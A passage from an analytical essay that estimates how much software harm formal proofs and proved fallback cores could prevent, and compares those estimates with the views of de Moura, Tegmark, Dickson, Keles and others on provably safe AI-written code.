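Some systems, such as aircraft and ventilators, can't stop safely the way a car can brake or a reactor can shut down. For these, the core needs a proved fallback that can do the essential job by itself, which requires a much larger specification than a safe stop. Attackers may also be able to bypass the core through hardware, using timing or a device that writes directly to memory.

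Including cores raises the middle estimate by harm from 15% to about 20% if owners start with the most dangerous code. This assumes that cores stop a quarter of the harm that single-property proofs don't prevent in operating systems, medical devices and learned systems, and that only owners who adopt proofs use cores. The quarter is a guess, and HACMS doesn't provide a better number because it measured whether attackers got through, not how much harm they would have done.

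### How the estimate compares with people's expectations

Leo de Moura expects proofs to spread through the whole foundation of modern software. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* lists cryptography, core libraries, storage engines, parsers, protocols and compilers, and predicts that engineers will rebuild them layer by layer. "The question is not whether this happens, but when," it says. De Moura was still presenting this vision in an October interview with Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

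If every part of cryptography and operating systems that people can specify had a full proof, and every owner adopted it, the middle estimate by harm would rise from 7% to 24%. No other change to just two classes would raise it as much, so de Moura is right to focus on these. Adoption is the doubtful assumption. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod support more formal specification but consider it infeasible to replace the deployed software wholesale. They want engineers to write specifications that can first serve as tests of existing code and later, where worthwhile, as the basis of a proof. They put the cost of the shared groundwork at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a tiny part of spending on AI, but no single company would gain enough to pay for it.

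De Moura also argues that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the whole system is correct by construction. This is true if the specifications fit together and cover everything one component needs from another. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found at the edges of verified systems suggest this condition is hard to meet.

Tegmark would go further and keep the neural network out of the finished product. A powerful network would discover an algorithm, and AI would then turn that algorithm into ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark compares this to asking a brilliant scientist to write down a method for flying a rocket instead of putting the scientist at the controls. He conjectures that smarter networks will be able to export a larger share of what they have learned as code.

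If Tegmark's proposal made learned systems as easy to specify, prove and adopt as flight control, the middle estimate for full proofs would rise only from 7% to 9%. The gain is small because learned systems account for only 15% of the assumed harm. That share will probably grow as people give AI more control over dangerous equipment, and the proposal would then matter more. But it is still a conjecture, because nobody has shown how to turn a network that recognises pedestrians into code that people can specify.

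Andrew Dickson is much more sceptical. His *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares plans for provably safe AI with the models that structural engineers use for bridges. Those models estimate forces and tolerances, and engineers don't treat them as proofs about the real bridge. Dickson thinks that advocates of provable safety expect far stronger guarantees than such models have ever provided.

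In a reply, one of Tegmark's collaborators accepts that the transition would be very difficult, but argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. That is reasonable for software, as the Paris Métro showed, but less so for traffic or the human body, which nobody designs.

Dickson's objection applies mainly to software that controls something physical. Even if proofs prevented no harm in control systems, medical devices and learned systems, the middle estimates would fall only from 7% to 5% and from 10% to 7%. Most of the covered harm is in cryptography and operating systems, whose important properties are about data and memory. So someone who accepts the objection can still expect proofs to be very useful against hackers.

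Keles expects verified components to sit inside systems that are otherwise unverified, with fewer of them close to the user. The estimate fits this view best, since in the middle case more than half of cryptographic and protocol code gets at least a proof of individual properties, compared with 9% of finance and administration code. Keles also warns that even proofs about machine code rely on large models of the processor and Linux, which people have to check in other ways. This matters more for r than for the other factors, because if those models are wrong in a way that attackers can use, a proof rules out less harm than it seems to.
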